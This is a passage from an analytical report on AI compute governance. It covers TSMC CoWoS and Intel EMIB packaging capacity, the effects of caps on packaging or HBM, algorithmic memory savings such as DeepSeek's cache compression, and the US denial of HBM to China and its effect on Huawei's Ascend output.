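| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–227,000 | Chen; Tom's Hardware |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* gives the same numbers for 2023 to 2025 but marks the 2025 number as an estimate, so it may have been a forecast instead of a count. For 2026, Tom's Hardware cites an October estimate of over 106,000, while TrendForce reported 120,000 to 140,000 in June. The 106,000 figure may be an average over the year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* cites an October report of more than 130,000, so about 130,000 seems the best current figure.

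On that figure, capacity grew about ninefold in three years. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reported a plan in May 2024 that would have led to about 60,000 wafers a month by now. TSMC reached more than twice that because demand kept exceeding its plans. Packaging supply can therefore respond strongly to high demand over two or three years.

The number of packages grew much less than the number of wafers, because packages got bigger. A wafer yields 27 H200s or 8 Rubins, so if TSMC had gone from making only H200s to making only Rubins, nine times as many wafers would have yielded 2.7 times as many packages.

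Packaging supply is much less elastic over a few months. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year* cites a December 2025 TrendForce report that Google had cut its 2026 TPU target by a million because it couldn't get enough CoWoS. Google evidently had no other packager ready.

### Intel's bridges

Intel's alternative is EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). Like CoWoS-L, it uses small silicon bridges, but Intel embeds them in the substrate and uses no interposer. Longer connections run through the substrate, where the wiring is coarser. Ordinary EMIB also has trouble getting power to the parts of a die above a bridge, because the current has to go around it. A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical vias through the bridge. Intel claims these reduce the voltage drop by 68–80%, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

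They call EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large accelerators, but consider it behind CoWoS in several respects, including capacitors and voltage regulators inside the package. Intel's results for HBM4E, the next version of HBM4, come from simulations.

In December 2026, Intel said it had begun the first production of a customer's EMIB-T package with an area of nine reticles. 聯合新聞網's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位* reports that Intel expects rapid growth in 2027 and has qualified HBM from three suppliers. TSMC was making packages of about five reticles and developing packages of nine reticles, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

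Intel may find it hard to match TSMC's yields. According to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾祭出先進封裝版摩爾定律 從9倍光罩挑戰40倍*, Intel says its older EMIB substrates reached yields well above 80%, but it gives no number for the new ones. The 80% figure isn't comparable with TSMC's 98%, which is for packages. If Intel finds a bad substrate before attaching the dies, it loses only the substrate.

Several companies plan to use EMIB:

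- Google reportedly chose EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU, and Liu (2026), in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification*, describes the TPU's move to EMIB as confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028* gives the size of the reported order.
- MediaTek, Google's partner on the next TPU, said that its next-generation program would use only EMIB-T, according to Wccftech's *MediaTek Says Its Next-Gen Program Will Only Use Intel's EMIB-T For Packaging* (2026).
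- Microsoft committed to EMIB for its own data-center chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* reports, but didn't disclose which chips or how many. Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft will EMIB von Intel Foundry verwenden* considers its Maia accelerators likely candidates.
- Intel also names Amazon's cloud business and the networking company Cisco as customers.

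Most of this is still only planned. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware found no named outside AI customer in volume production with EMIB. It expected GPUs that need the most bandwidth to stay on CoWoS longer than Google's or Meta's chips. Google could also go back to TSMC. Nenni treats its choice as still contested in *Could Google's Next TPU Shift Back to TSMC*, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, hinted in October that TSMC would help customers who couldn't get enough EMIB-T.

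If Google's order is real, it is large. Three million packages the size of a B300 or a Rubin would take 214,000–375,000 CoWoS wafers, or 7–12% of TSMC's planned output for 2028.

### Other packagers and other methods

ASE and Amkor are expanding too. TrendForce relays an estimate that TSMC's packaging partners would add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000. Some of this added capacity may be for finishing TSMC's own interposers, and would not help much if a government restricted TSMC. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the large cloud companies are looking to Amkor and UMC, another Taiwanese contract chipmaker. TrendForce reports that Amkor is also adding EMIB assembly for Intel, which set up the process at Amkor's plant in Songdo, South Korea.

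Samsung also develops "2.5D" packaging, which places dies side by side on dense wiring. Ahmad and colleagues describe its proposal for an eight-layer silicon interposer that would carry HBM4E at up to 12 gigabits per second per pin. This suggests Samsung could package advanced accelerators, but a design presented at a conference is weaker evidence than a customer's order.

Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer with a larger rectangular panel. A square interposer with the area of nine reticles would measure about 88 mm on each side, and only five would fit on a 12-inch wafer, so 45% of the wafer would be wasted. Panels waste less, and Intel already makes EMIB substrates on them. But TechInsights' *2026 Advanced Packaging Outlook Report* notes that standards for panels are still emerging. Ahmad and colleagues also saw severe warping in a 240 mm square test package that Intel exhibited.

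Wafer-scale chips such as Cerebras's avoid packaging many dies together, but they face the shortage of SRAM described earlier.

Another method is to bond dies directly on top of each other. TSMC calls its version SoIC, and SemiWiki reports that SoIC connections are 6 micrometres apart in current production. TSMC says it can then put the bonded dies into a CoWoS package, so SoIC mostly complements CoWoS. Intel is exploring bonding DRAM directly onto the processor, which could remove the need for both an interposer and separate HBM stacks if Intel can solve the cooling problem in such designs.

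### How long a cap on TSMC would bind

If a government froze TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, world capacity would fall short of current plans by 70,000–97,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and by 130,000 in 2028. To make up for this, TSMC's rivals would have to build more lines than they already plan to, because the planned lines would be built even without the freeze.

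If rivals started with about 55,000 wafers a month, they would need to reach about 185,000, or 3.4 times as many. TSMC's capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and almost doubled in 2025, so it took about a year and a half to grow 3.4-fold. Waiting for equipment would add seven to nine months, though the freeze might shorten that wait, since TSMC would no longer be buying equipment for new lines. Designers would need to adapt their chips to the new packages in the meantime. At best, then, rivals might replace the lost capacity in a little over two years.

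History suggests a longer delay. CoWoS was already in short supply in 2023, but Intel only began production of its first nine-reticle package for a customer in late 2026. Designers had less reason to switch during that shortage than they would under a cap, though, because they could expect TSMC to catch up. A cap on TSMC alone would probably bind for two to four years, with some accelerators moving to other packagers sooner.

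TSMC could help chip designers move away from CoWoS. Hardwareluxx points out that Microsoft can have TSMC make the dies and Intel package them. A cap limited to TSMC's packaging plants would allow this, and TSMC would still earn money from the wafers.

### What a wider cap would catch

To last longer, a cap would have to cover silicon and organic interposers, bridges in an interposer or a substrate, panels, and probably direct bonding of memory to processors. Regulators would have to supervise TSMC, Intel, Samsung, ASE, SPIL and Amkor, and perhaps interposer makers such as UMC and GlobalFoundries. The sites would include Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and New Mexico, where Intel makes its bridges. TSMC and Amkor also plan to package chips in the United States from 2028 or 2029.

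If the cap applied to every package with dense wiring between dies, it would affect many ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* reports that nearly all of Intel's high-end PC and server processors rely on EMIB or on Foveros, Intel's method of stacking dies. Intel says it has shipped over 150 million units with the two methods, compared with the 16 million accelerators Chan and colleagues expect for 2026. Intel's Stratix 10 programmable chips also use this packaging.

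Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %* reports that AMD's current Ryzen chips need no advanced packaging, but that the next generation, Zen 6, will use InFO, the TSMC method that Apple chose for the iPhone's processor. A definition that included InFO would therefore affect AMD's PC processors and phones. By contrast, most phones and laptops don't use CoWoS, and neither do consumer graphics cards from AMD and Nvidia.

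A cap limited to packages that contain HBM would spare all of these current PC and phone chips, though not supercomputer processors or some networking chips. But it would be nearly the same as a cap on HBM itself, and regulators could enforce an HBM cap more easily because they would have to monitor three memory makers rather than a growing number of packagers.

### Packaging compared with HBM

Restricting CoWoS would be less effective than restricting HBM, mainly because companies can replace CoWoS without giving up HBM. The designers moving to Intel's EMIB are keeping their HBM. Microsoft's Maia 300, for example, has eight HBM4 stacks totaling 288 GB. Intel qualified HBM from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to IT之家's *英特尔认证三星、SK 海力士、美光三家 HBM 供应商，启动先进封装生产*, so its customers depend on the same three memory makers as TSMC's. A cap on HBM would therefore limit an accelerator's memory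 whichever company packaged it, even if Intel's packaging put it beyond the reach of a cap on CoWoS.

Intel, ASE and Amkor are adding packaging capacity alongside TSMC, while nearly all HBM still comes from its three existing makers. This makes packaging a weaker point of control than HBM, though the growth figures alone don't show it. The growth that TrendForce forecast for HBM consumption in 2026 is not far below the growth in CoWoS capacity.

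For the first year or two, however, a cap on TSMC's CoWoS output could reduce the number of accelerators more than an equal percentage cut in HBM, because designers can cut the HBM on each chip more easily than they can shrink the package. A government that wanted a quick effect might therefore cap both, and rely on the HBM cap once other packagers had caught up. The CoWoS cap would stay effective for longer if Intel's nine-reticle packages have poor yields in 2027, or if Google returns to TSMC.

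## Running AI with less memory through better algorithms

Developers can also respond to a shortage of HBM by changing their models. Between the release of its first models in November 2023 and September 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek cut the memory that each token of a conversation takes up by a factor of 437. Savings like this weaken a cap on HBM, but how much depends on whether the savings can continue and on what developers use in place of HBM.

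### What fills the memory

When a language model runs, its weights and key-value cache take up most of the memory. The weights stay the same size, while the cache grows with every token.

The cache exists because of attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into the calculation of the next one. In each layer of the model, the chip computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. It compares a third list, the new token's query, with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches, the more of its value goes into the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so operators store them instead of computing them again. Each layer runs several of these comparisons side by side, and each one is called a head. The size of the cache is:

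cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

*Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) lists 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each for Llama 3 70B. Each head stores both a key and a value for every token, so at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one token takes 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes in each layer, or 327,680 bytes over 80 layers. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, which developers usually round to 128,000, therefore takes 43 GB, the figure used earlier for a long conversation.

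### Storing fewer keys and values

Llama 3 70B already uses one of these savings, called grouped-query attention. Its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, eight heads to a set. If each head had its own set, the same conversation would take 344 GB, more than a Rubin GPU holds. Multi-query attention keeps a single set for all heads, which would cut the 43 GB to about 5 GB.

Sharing keys and values between attention heads reduces quality somewhat. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) reports that multi-query attention makes models worse and sometimes makes training unstable, while sharing within a moderate number of groups gives nearly the quality of separate heads. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) states that both multi-query and grouped attention degrade performance.

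DeepSeek's alternative, latent attention, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers and stores only that. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, or 70,272 bytes over its 61 layers, which is 57 times less than separate heads would need. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the quality as comparable to that of separate heads. Few large models still had separate heads by then, so the gain over current practice was smaller. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the caches of Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which use grouped-query attention, are 4.7 and 7.3 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's.

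### Storing fewer tokens and fewer layers

Latent attention still keeps an entry for every token in every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that merge neighbouring tokens into one entry and, in some layers, use only the entries that seem most relevant to the new token. The models keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27% as much arithmetic per token.

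In September 2026, DeepSeek went further with a model that also shares cache entries between layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, which can be derived from its published dimensions. Only 4 of the model's 40 layers create entries that cover the whole conversation, and the other layers either reuse them or use only recent tokens. Three of the four create one entry for every two tokens and the fourth creates one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes for 512 four-bit numbers and their scaling factors, plus about 68 bytes for a search key. That is about 356 bytes per entry, or 890 bytes per token.

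| Model | Method | Bytes per token | GB for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, if it had separate heads | none | 2,621,440 | 2,621 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | grouped-query attention | 516,096 | 516 |
| Llama 3 70B | grouped-query attention | 327,680 | 328 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent attention | 70,272 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | merged and selected tokens | about 3,600 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | the same, shared between layers, at four bits | 890 | 0.9 |

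The last two rows leave out the uncompressed recent tokens, which take a small, fixed amount of memory. The table also compares different models, and some of them can't handle a million tokens.

V4.1-Flash beats V4-Flash on most benchmarks with a smaller cache, but it also has nearly twice as many weights, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. It might have done even better with a larger cache. DeepSeek also warns that the model could select the wrong entries in situations its tests didn't cover.

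Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. Zhao and colleagues name Mamba-2 and Lightning Attention as examples. The summary can lose details from early in a long text. Zhao and colleagues note a similar weakness in models that keep only a window of recent tokens.

### Using fewer bits

Storing weights at 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they take. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts, which make up most of the model, at 4 bits. V4.1-Flash also stores its main cache at 4 bits, and DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of quality. DeepSeek trained the model with the rounded numbers so that the weights could adjust to them. It kept the cache of recent tokens at 8 bits because rounding damaged that part more.

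In March 2026, Google published TurboQuant, which compresses an existing model's cache from 16 bits to 3 without retraining. InvestorPlace's *What TurboQuant Actually Means for AI Memory Stocks* (2026) reports a sixfold memory saving and no loss of accuracy in Google's own tests. Going from 16 bits to 3 would by itself give a 5.3-fold saving.

A developer that already uses four bits can save little more memory this way. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory use by 75%, while going from 4 to 2 would cut only another 12.5% of the original amount.

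### Less arithmetic but more memory

Mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic but not the memory needed to hold their weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. However, all 671 billion weights must be available, because the next token may use any of the experts. At 8 bits per weight, V3 takes up 671 GB and the Llama model 405 GB.

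The saving in bandwidth also shrinks as operators batch requests. If 100 users' tokens each choose 8 of V3's 256 experts independently, the batch uses about 96% of the experts, so the chips read almost the whole model at every step. Mixture-of-experts therefore helps developers who lack computing power more than those who lack HBM. Under a tight HBM cap, some developers might choose models with fewer weights and use each weight more often.

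Another technique, speculative decoding, reduces how often the chip reads the weights. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. V4.1-Flash drafts up to five tokens at a time. If each pass produced three tokens on average, the chip would read the weights a third as often per token. This saves memory bandwidth but not capacity, and it wastes the arithmetic spent on wrong predictions.

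The most rapid progress has come from fitting more ability into fewer weights. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposed that ability per weight grows exponentially, and on reasoning benchmarks it has doubled about every 3.5 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether the same holds for facts. If it did, accuracy on factual questions would rise by about 15 percentage points a year for models of a given size. Across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, the measured gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers apparently can't make a small model remember more facts, even though they can improve its reasoning, and this limits how far the weights can shrink.

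### Moving data out of HBM

Facts may not need to be stored in HBM, though. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a large table in which a model looks up entries using the last few tokens of text. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chip can't determine which experts it needs until it has calculated the preceding layers. With Engram, the text alone determines which entries the chip needs, so the server can fetch them from its ordinary DRAM while the chip is still calculating the first layer.

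Cheng and colleagues added a table with 100 billion parameters to two small models and kept the whole table in ordinary DRAM. This reduced the models' output speed by 1.9% and 2.8%. In separate tests on models of up to 10 billion parameters, they moved some of the experts' parameters into a table. Quality was best when they moved 20–25%, and it still matched the original model's when they moved about 60%. When they switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept only 29% of its score on one set of trivia questions, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The table apparently holds much of the factual knowledge that developers have been unable to compress.

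V4.1-Flash uses Engram at full scale. Its Engram tables have 196 billion parameters, about a quarter of the model's total, and take up 196 GB at 8 bits. DeepSeek keeps the tables in ordinary DRAM when it serves the model to users, but moves them to the accelerators' own memory during reinforcement learning, partly because the servers would otherwise run out of DRAM. Engram therefore saves HBM in serving but not in that part of training. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping the tables in a pool of memory outside the accelerators, which would reduce hardware costs.

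Operators can also move caches to DRAM and solid-state drives (SSDs), as Huawei's Unified Cache Manager (UCM) does. UCM's documentation explains that conversations with AI agents often repeat the same project code, instructions and history. If the cache for that text is still in storage, the operator can load it instead of running prefill again. vLLM's *UCM Store Deployment Guide* describes each server's DRAM as the fast tier, with shared storage behind it.

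Huawei claims that its Unified Cache Manager cuts response delays by up to 90% and raises output up to 22-fold (Total Telecom, 2025). An earlier version of the software's documentation gives a three- to tenfold reduction in delay. These figures don't measure how much HBM the system saves. Much of the benefit comes from avoiding repeated prefill, which mainly saves arithmetic. While a conversation waits for the user's next message, its cache needs no HBM, but during decode the chip still has to read the cache at every step.

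Smaller caches make this kind of storage more practical. Over a 10 GB/s link, loading the 43 GB cache of a long Llama 3 70B conversation takes more than four seconds, while loading V4.1-Flash's cache for a million tokens takes about 0.1 seconds.

In December 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax released M4, a model that combines several of these methods. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that a new form of attention cuts the cache to a quarter and that another technique moves most of the rest to SSDs. In MiniMax's own benchmark, M4 on a Huawei chip produced three times as many tokens per second as Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, did on Nvidia's GB300. The Huawei chip has half the HBM and half the memory bandwidth of the GB300, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. Because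 the two chips ran different models, the benchmark can't separate the chip's effect from the model's, and nobody independent seems to have repeated it.

M4 still needs a lot of memory for its 2.74 trillion weights, which would take up 1,370 GB at four bits each. If the Huawei chip has 144 GB, half as much as a B300, the weights alone would fill almost ten chips.

### Savings in training

Other methods save memory during training. The 16 bytes per weight mentioned earlier are commonly divided into 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which training should change it) and 12 for the optimizer, the procedure that changes the weight. The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running statistics, at 4 bytes each.

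Developers often train many copies of a model in parallel on different data. If 64 copies of a 70-billion-weight model each kept all 16 bytes per weight, they would need about 72,000 GB, the memory of 249 Rubins. Sharding removes the duplicates by storing only a part on each chip and having the chips exchange parts as needed, which increases traffic between them. Sharding only the optimizer's 12 bytes cuts the total to about 19,000 GB, and sharding everything cuts it to 1,120 GB, plus working space. Large developers have done this for years, so a cap wouldn't prompt them to start.

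Recomputation saves memory by doing more arithmetic. Training normally stores the intermediate results of every layer until it calculates the gradients. Developers can instead discard these results and recalculate them when needed, which requires up to about a third more arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4's software lets its developers choose which results to discard. Recomputation would become more attractive if a cap made HBM scarce while processors remained plentiful.

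A simpler optimizer also needs less memory. For its largest tables, V4.1-Flash uses an optimizer that keeps one running statistic per weight instead of two. Dropping the second statistic, which takes 4 bytes per weight, saves 784 GB for the Engram tables alone. DeepSeek reports better results with this optimizer than with Adam, the usual choice. Storing the remaining statistic at 16 bits instead of 32 would save another 2 bytes per weight. Together, the two changes would cut memory from 16 bytes per weight to 10, a much smaller gain than developers have made with the cache.

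### How quickly savings offset a cap

Suppose that the HBM needed for a unit of AI output halves every year, and a government cuts the supply of HBM by 50%. The accelerators made in the first year can then do half as much as before. A year later, the same amount of HBM supports twice as much work, so output is back at its previous level. In general, the time to recover is

t = ln(1 ÷ (1 − c)) ÷ ln g

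where c is the share of HBM removed and g is the factor by which output per gigabyte grows each year. With g = 2, a 50% cut lasts one year and a 90% cut lasts 3.3 years. With g = 3, they last about eight months and 2.1 years. To hold output at half its old level, the government would have to halve the cap again every year.

But the previous level is a poor baseline, because output would have kept growing without a cap. The table assumes that HBM supply would otherwise grow by 70% a year, roughly what TrendForce forecast for 2026, and that the cap holds it at half its starting level.

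| Years after the cut | New output without a cap | New output with the cap | Capped output as a share of uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 11.6 | 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 39 | 4 | 10% |

So output under the cap returns to its old level after a year, but it falls further and further below what it would have been without the cap. The cap would soon fail to keep AI below a fixed level of capability, though it would give a government some more time to prepare.

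These figures cover only the accelerators made each year, but better algorithms also run on chips already installed. If the installed stock of HBM grew by 50% in a year despite the cap, as in the earlier CoWoS example, and output per gigabyte doubled, total output would triple.

The right value of g is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts this estimate and notes that the rate depends strongly on the chosen score. Both papers measure the cost of all resources, so the rate for memory alone could be higher or lower.

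Gundlach and colleagues also find that running the best available models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. A cap would therefore probably do little to stop companies from matching the best models of a year or two earlier. It would do more to slow the newest models, because their growing needs use up the savings from better algorithms.

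Cache savings can't continue at the recent rate for long. The caches for 500 conversations of 200,000 tokens each take up about 7,000 GB with DeepSeek-V3, but only 89 GB with V4.1-Flash. If V4.1-Flash stored its 552 billion main weights at four bits, they would take up 276 GB, so removing the caches entirely would cut the combined 365 GB by only 24%. After that, further savings would have to come from the weights, where Engram and similar methods move data into ordinary DRAM, which would add to the demand for memory that phones and PCs also need.

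It is hard to judge how much memory other companies could still save this way. A developer whose caches resemble DeepSeek-V3's could shrink them 79-fold, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't publish details of their caches. If they already use similar methods, today's demand for HBM already reflects the savings, and they can't make the same savings again.

### Whether scarcity speeds up the research

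A cap could also bring the memory savings sooner. The most direct support comes from MiniMax, which says that HBM, which is relatively scarce in China, was its biggest constraint while developing M4, so its engineers designed the model to keep as little data in HBM as possible. Gizmochina (2025) likewise links Huawei's cache manager to the company's plans to rely less on HBM.

On the other hand, much of the research came before the shortage or from companies with good access to HBM. Multi-query attention dates from 2019 and grouped-query attention from 2023. DeepSeek published V3, with its latent attention, in December 2024, the month the United States restricted HBM, so it must have designed the model earlier. TurboQuant came from Google, one of the largest buyers of HBM. Wealthy companies also want to save memory, since HBM makes up more than half of the component cost of an AI chip. DeepSeek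 presents V4.1-Flash mainly as a way to make long tasks for AI agents cheaper.

DeepSeek's caches allow a rough test of the scarcity view. They shrank from about 389,000 bytes per token in November 2023 to 70,272 in December 2024, halving about every 5.3 months. From then until September 2026, they halved every 3.3 months. Progress was faster after the restriction, as that view predicts. But the comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three models from one company, and demand for long conversations grew everywhere during the same period.

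HBM scarcity probably speeds up this research somewhat, but it has more influence on which methods companies adopt. A smaller cache is useful whatever HBM costs, but moving a cache to SSDs or recalculating intermediate results makes little sense when HBM is cheap.

The extra speed matters because only savings caused by the cap can close the gap between capped and uncapped output. Savings that would have happened anyway raise both. Suppose a cap keeps HBM at half its uncapped level every year. If output per gigabyte would double each year without the cap but grows 2.5-fold a year with it, capped output catches up after 3.1 years. If it grows only 2.2-fold a year with the cap, catching up takes 7.3 years.

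Even that calculation holds only if the savings stay with the companies under the cap. DeepSeek publishes its models and methods, and MiniMax hopes to release M4's weights. If a restriction applies to only one country, companies elsewhere can adopt the methods developed in response to it and use them with all the HBM they can buy.

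## Checking the predictions against the denial of HBM to China

Since December 2024, the United States has barred the sale of advanced HBM to Chinese companies. No other restriction on HBM has a comparable record, so this one is the best available check on the predictions. Huawei, China's largest designer of accelerators, used stockpiled memory for over a year and then put slower memory on about half of its chips. The rule itself seems to have done very little harm to Chinese phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

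### From the first warnings to late 2026

The American rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted accelerators and chipmaking tools but did little about memory, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Chinese companies could still buy HBM abroad and attach it to processors of their own design. American officials then signalled for nine months that this would change, according to AI Frontiers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put its rule into effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of it, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024).

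Chinese buyers stocked up before the deadline. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including the 7 million already mentioned, sent in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and indirect shipments brought the total to 13 million. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung, but the SemiAnalysis breakdown is more detailed and probably more accurate. Samsung had so much to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western accelerator designers.

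Some HBM went on reaching China through unofficial channels after the deadline.

A year later, the US government again allowed sales of some finished chips to China. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included independent testing and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. The Chinese government restricted imports because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

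Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason, but BIS had published its rule on remote access to data centers the day before. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* notes that American policy still allowed vetted Chinese companies to buy H200s, though not the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The ban on separate HBM stacks remained in place throughout.

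### How many chips the stockpile could make

Huawei's accelerators are called Ascend, and its main model in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks of 16 GB each. The usual claim is that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million of these chips. The calculation is:

chips = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

Dividing 13 million stacks by eight gives 1.6 million chips, so the claim assumes that packaging never fails. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work, which lowers the total to 1.3 million. It also assumes that Huawei got only 80% of the stacks, which lowers it further to about 1.04 million.

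Epoch AI then subtracts the stacks Huawei had already used. It estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei produced 300,000 of the older 910B chips, which have four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C. At 80% yield, making those chips used 7.6 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 chips in 2026.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei made 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest had four stacks each, Huawei used about 7 million stacks that year. China therefore received about as much HBM in the month between the announcement and the deadline as Huawei used in all of 2025. A government planning a cap could avoid this by counting purchases from the day of the announcement.

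### Chinese HBM has arrived late

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is the country's main hope for replacing the foreign stacks. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, and expected large-scale production in 2026. By January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* reported that technical barriers and demands for local equipment had delayed production.

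AI Frontiers forecast in February 2026 that Chinese makers would produce about 7 million "dies" of HBM that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. These figures are consistent only if "dies" means stacks. At a 70% yield and eight stacks per accelerator, 7 million stacks would be enough for 612,500 accelerators. If the forecast meant individual dies, with eight in each stack, they would make 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators at the same yield.

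Patel and colleagues had been much more cautious, expecting about 2 million stacks from CXMT in 2026. They said this was enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs, but at eight stacks per chip it is enough for 250,000 at most. Epoch AI later estimated that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would supply the HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. At four stacks per chip, those finished accelerators would contain just under a million stacks.

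Even a million may be an overestimate. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only 20–30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report with unnamed sources. One source said CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

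At those yields, CXMT has to start making 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each one it can sell. It went ahead anyway because its customers couldn't get enough HBM elsewhere. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that HBM from unofficial sources typically costs Chinese buyers several times the price outside China.

### Where Huawei's memory came from in 2026

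Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 1.5 million, nearly twice the 2025 figure. The table breaks this down by memory source. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, with arithmetic measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Share of arithmetic | Share of memory bandwidth |
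|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 43% | 31% |
| Ascend 910C | The stockpile, and foreign HBM obtained in 2025 | 430,000 | 39% | 36% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 14% | 25% |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM obtained in 2026 | 80,000 | 5% | 8% |

The forecast by Patel and colleagues was nearly right about chips with Chinese HBM. It was wrong about the total mainly because Huawei used slower memory in half of its chips, and they had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for the leading language models and for serving them at scale.

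These estimates are less independent than they look. Epoch AI takes CXMT's HBM capacity from SemiAnalysis, which openly campaigns for stricter controls. Epoch AI also describes its own figure for foreign HBM obtained after the rule as highly speculative. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this supports only the total.

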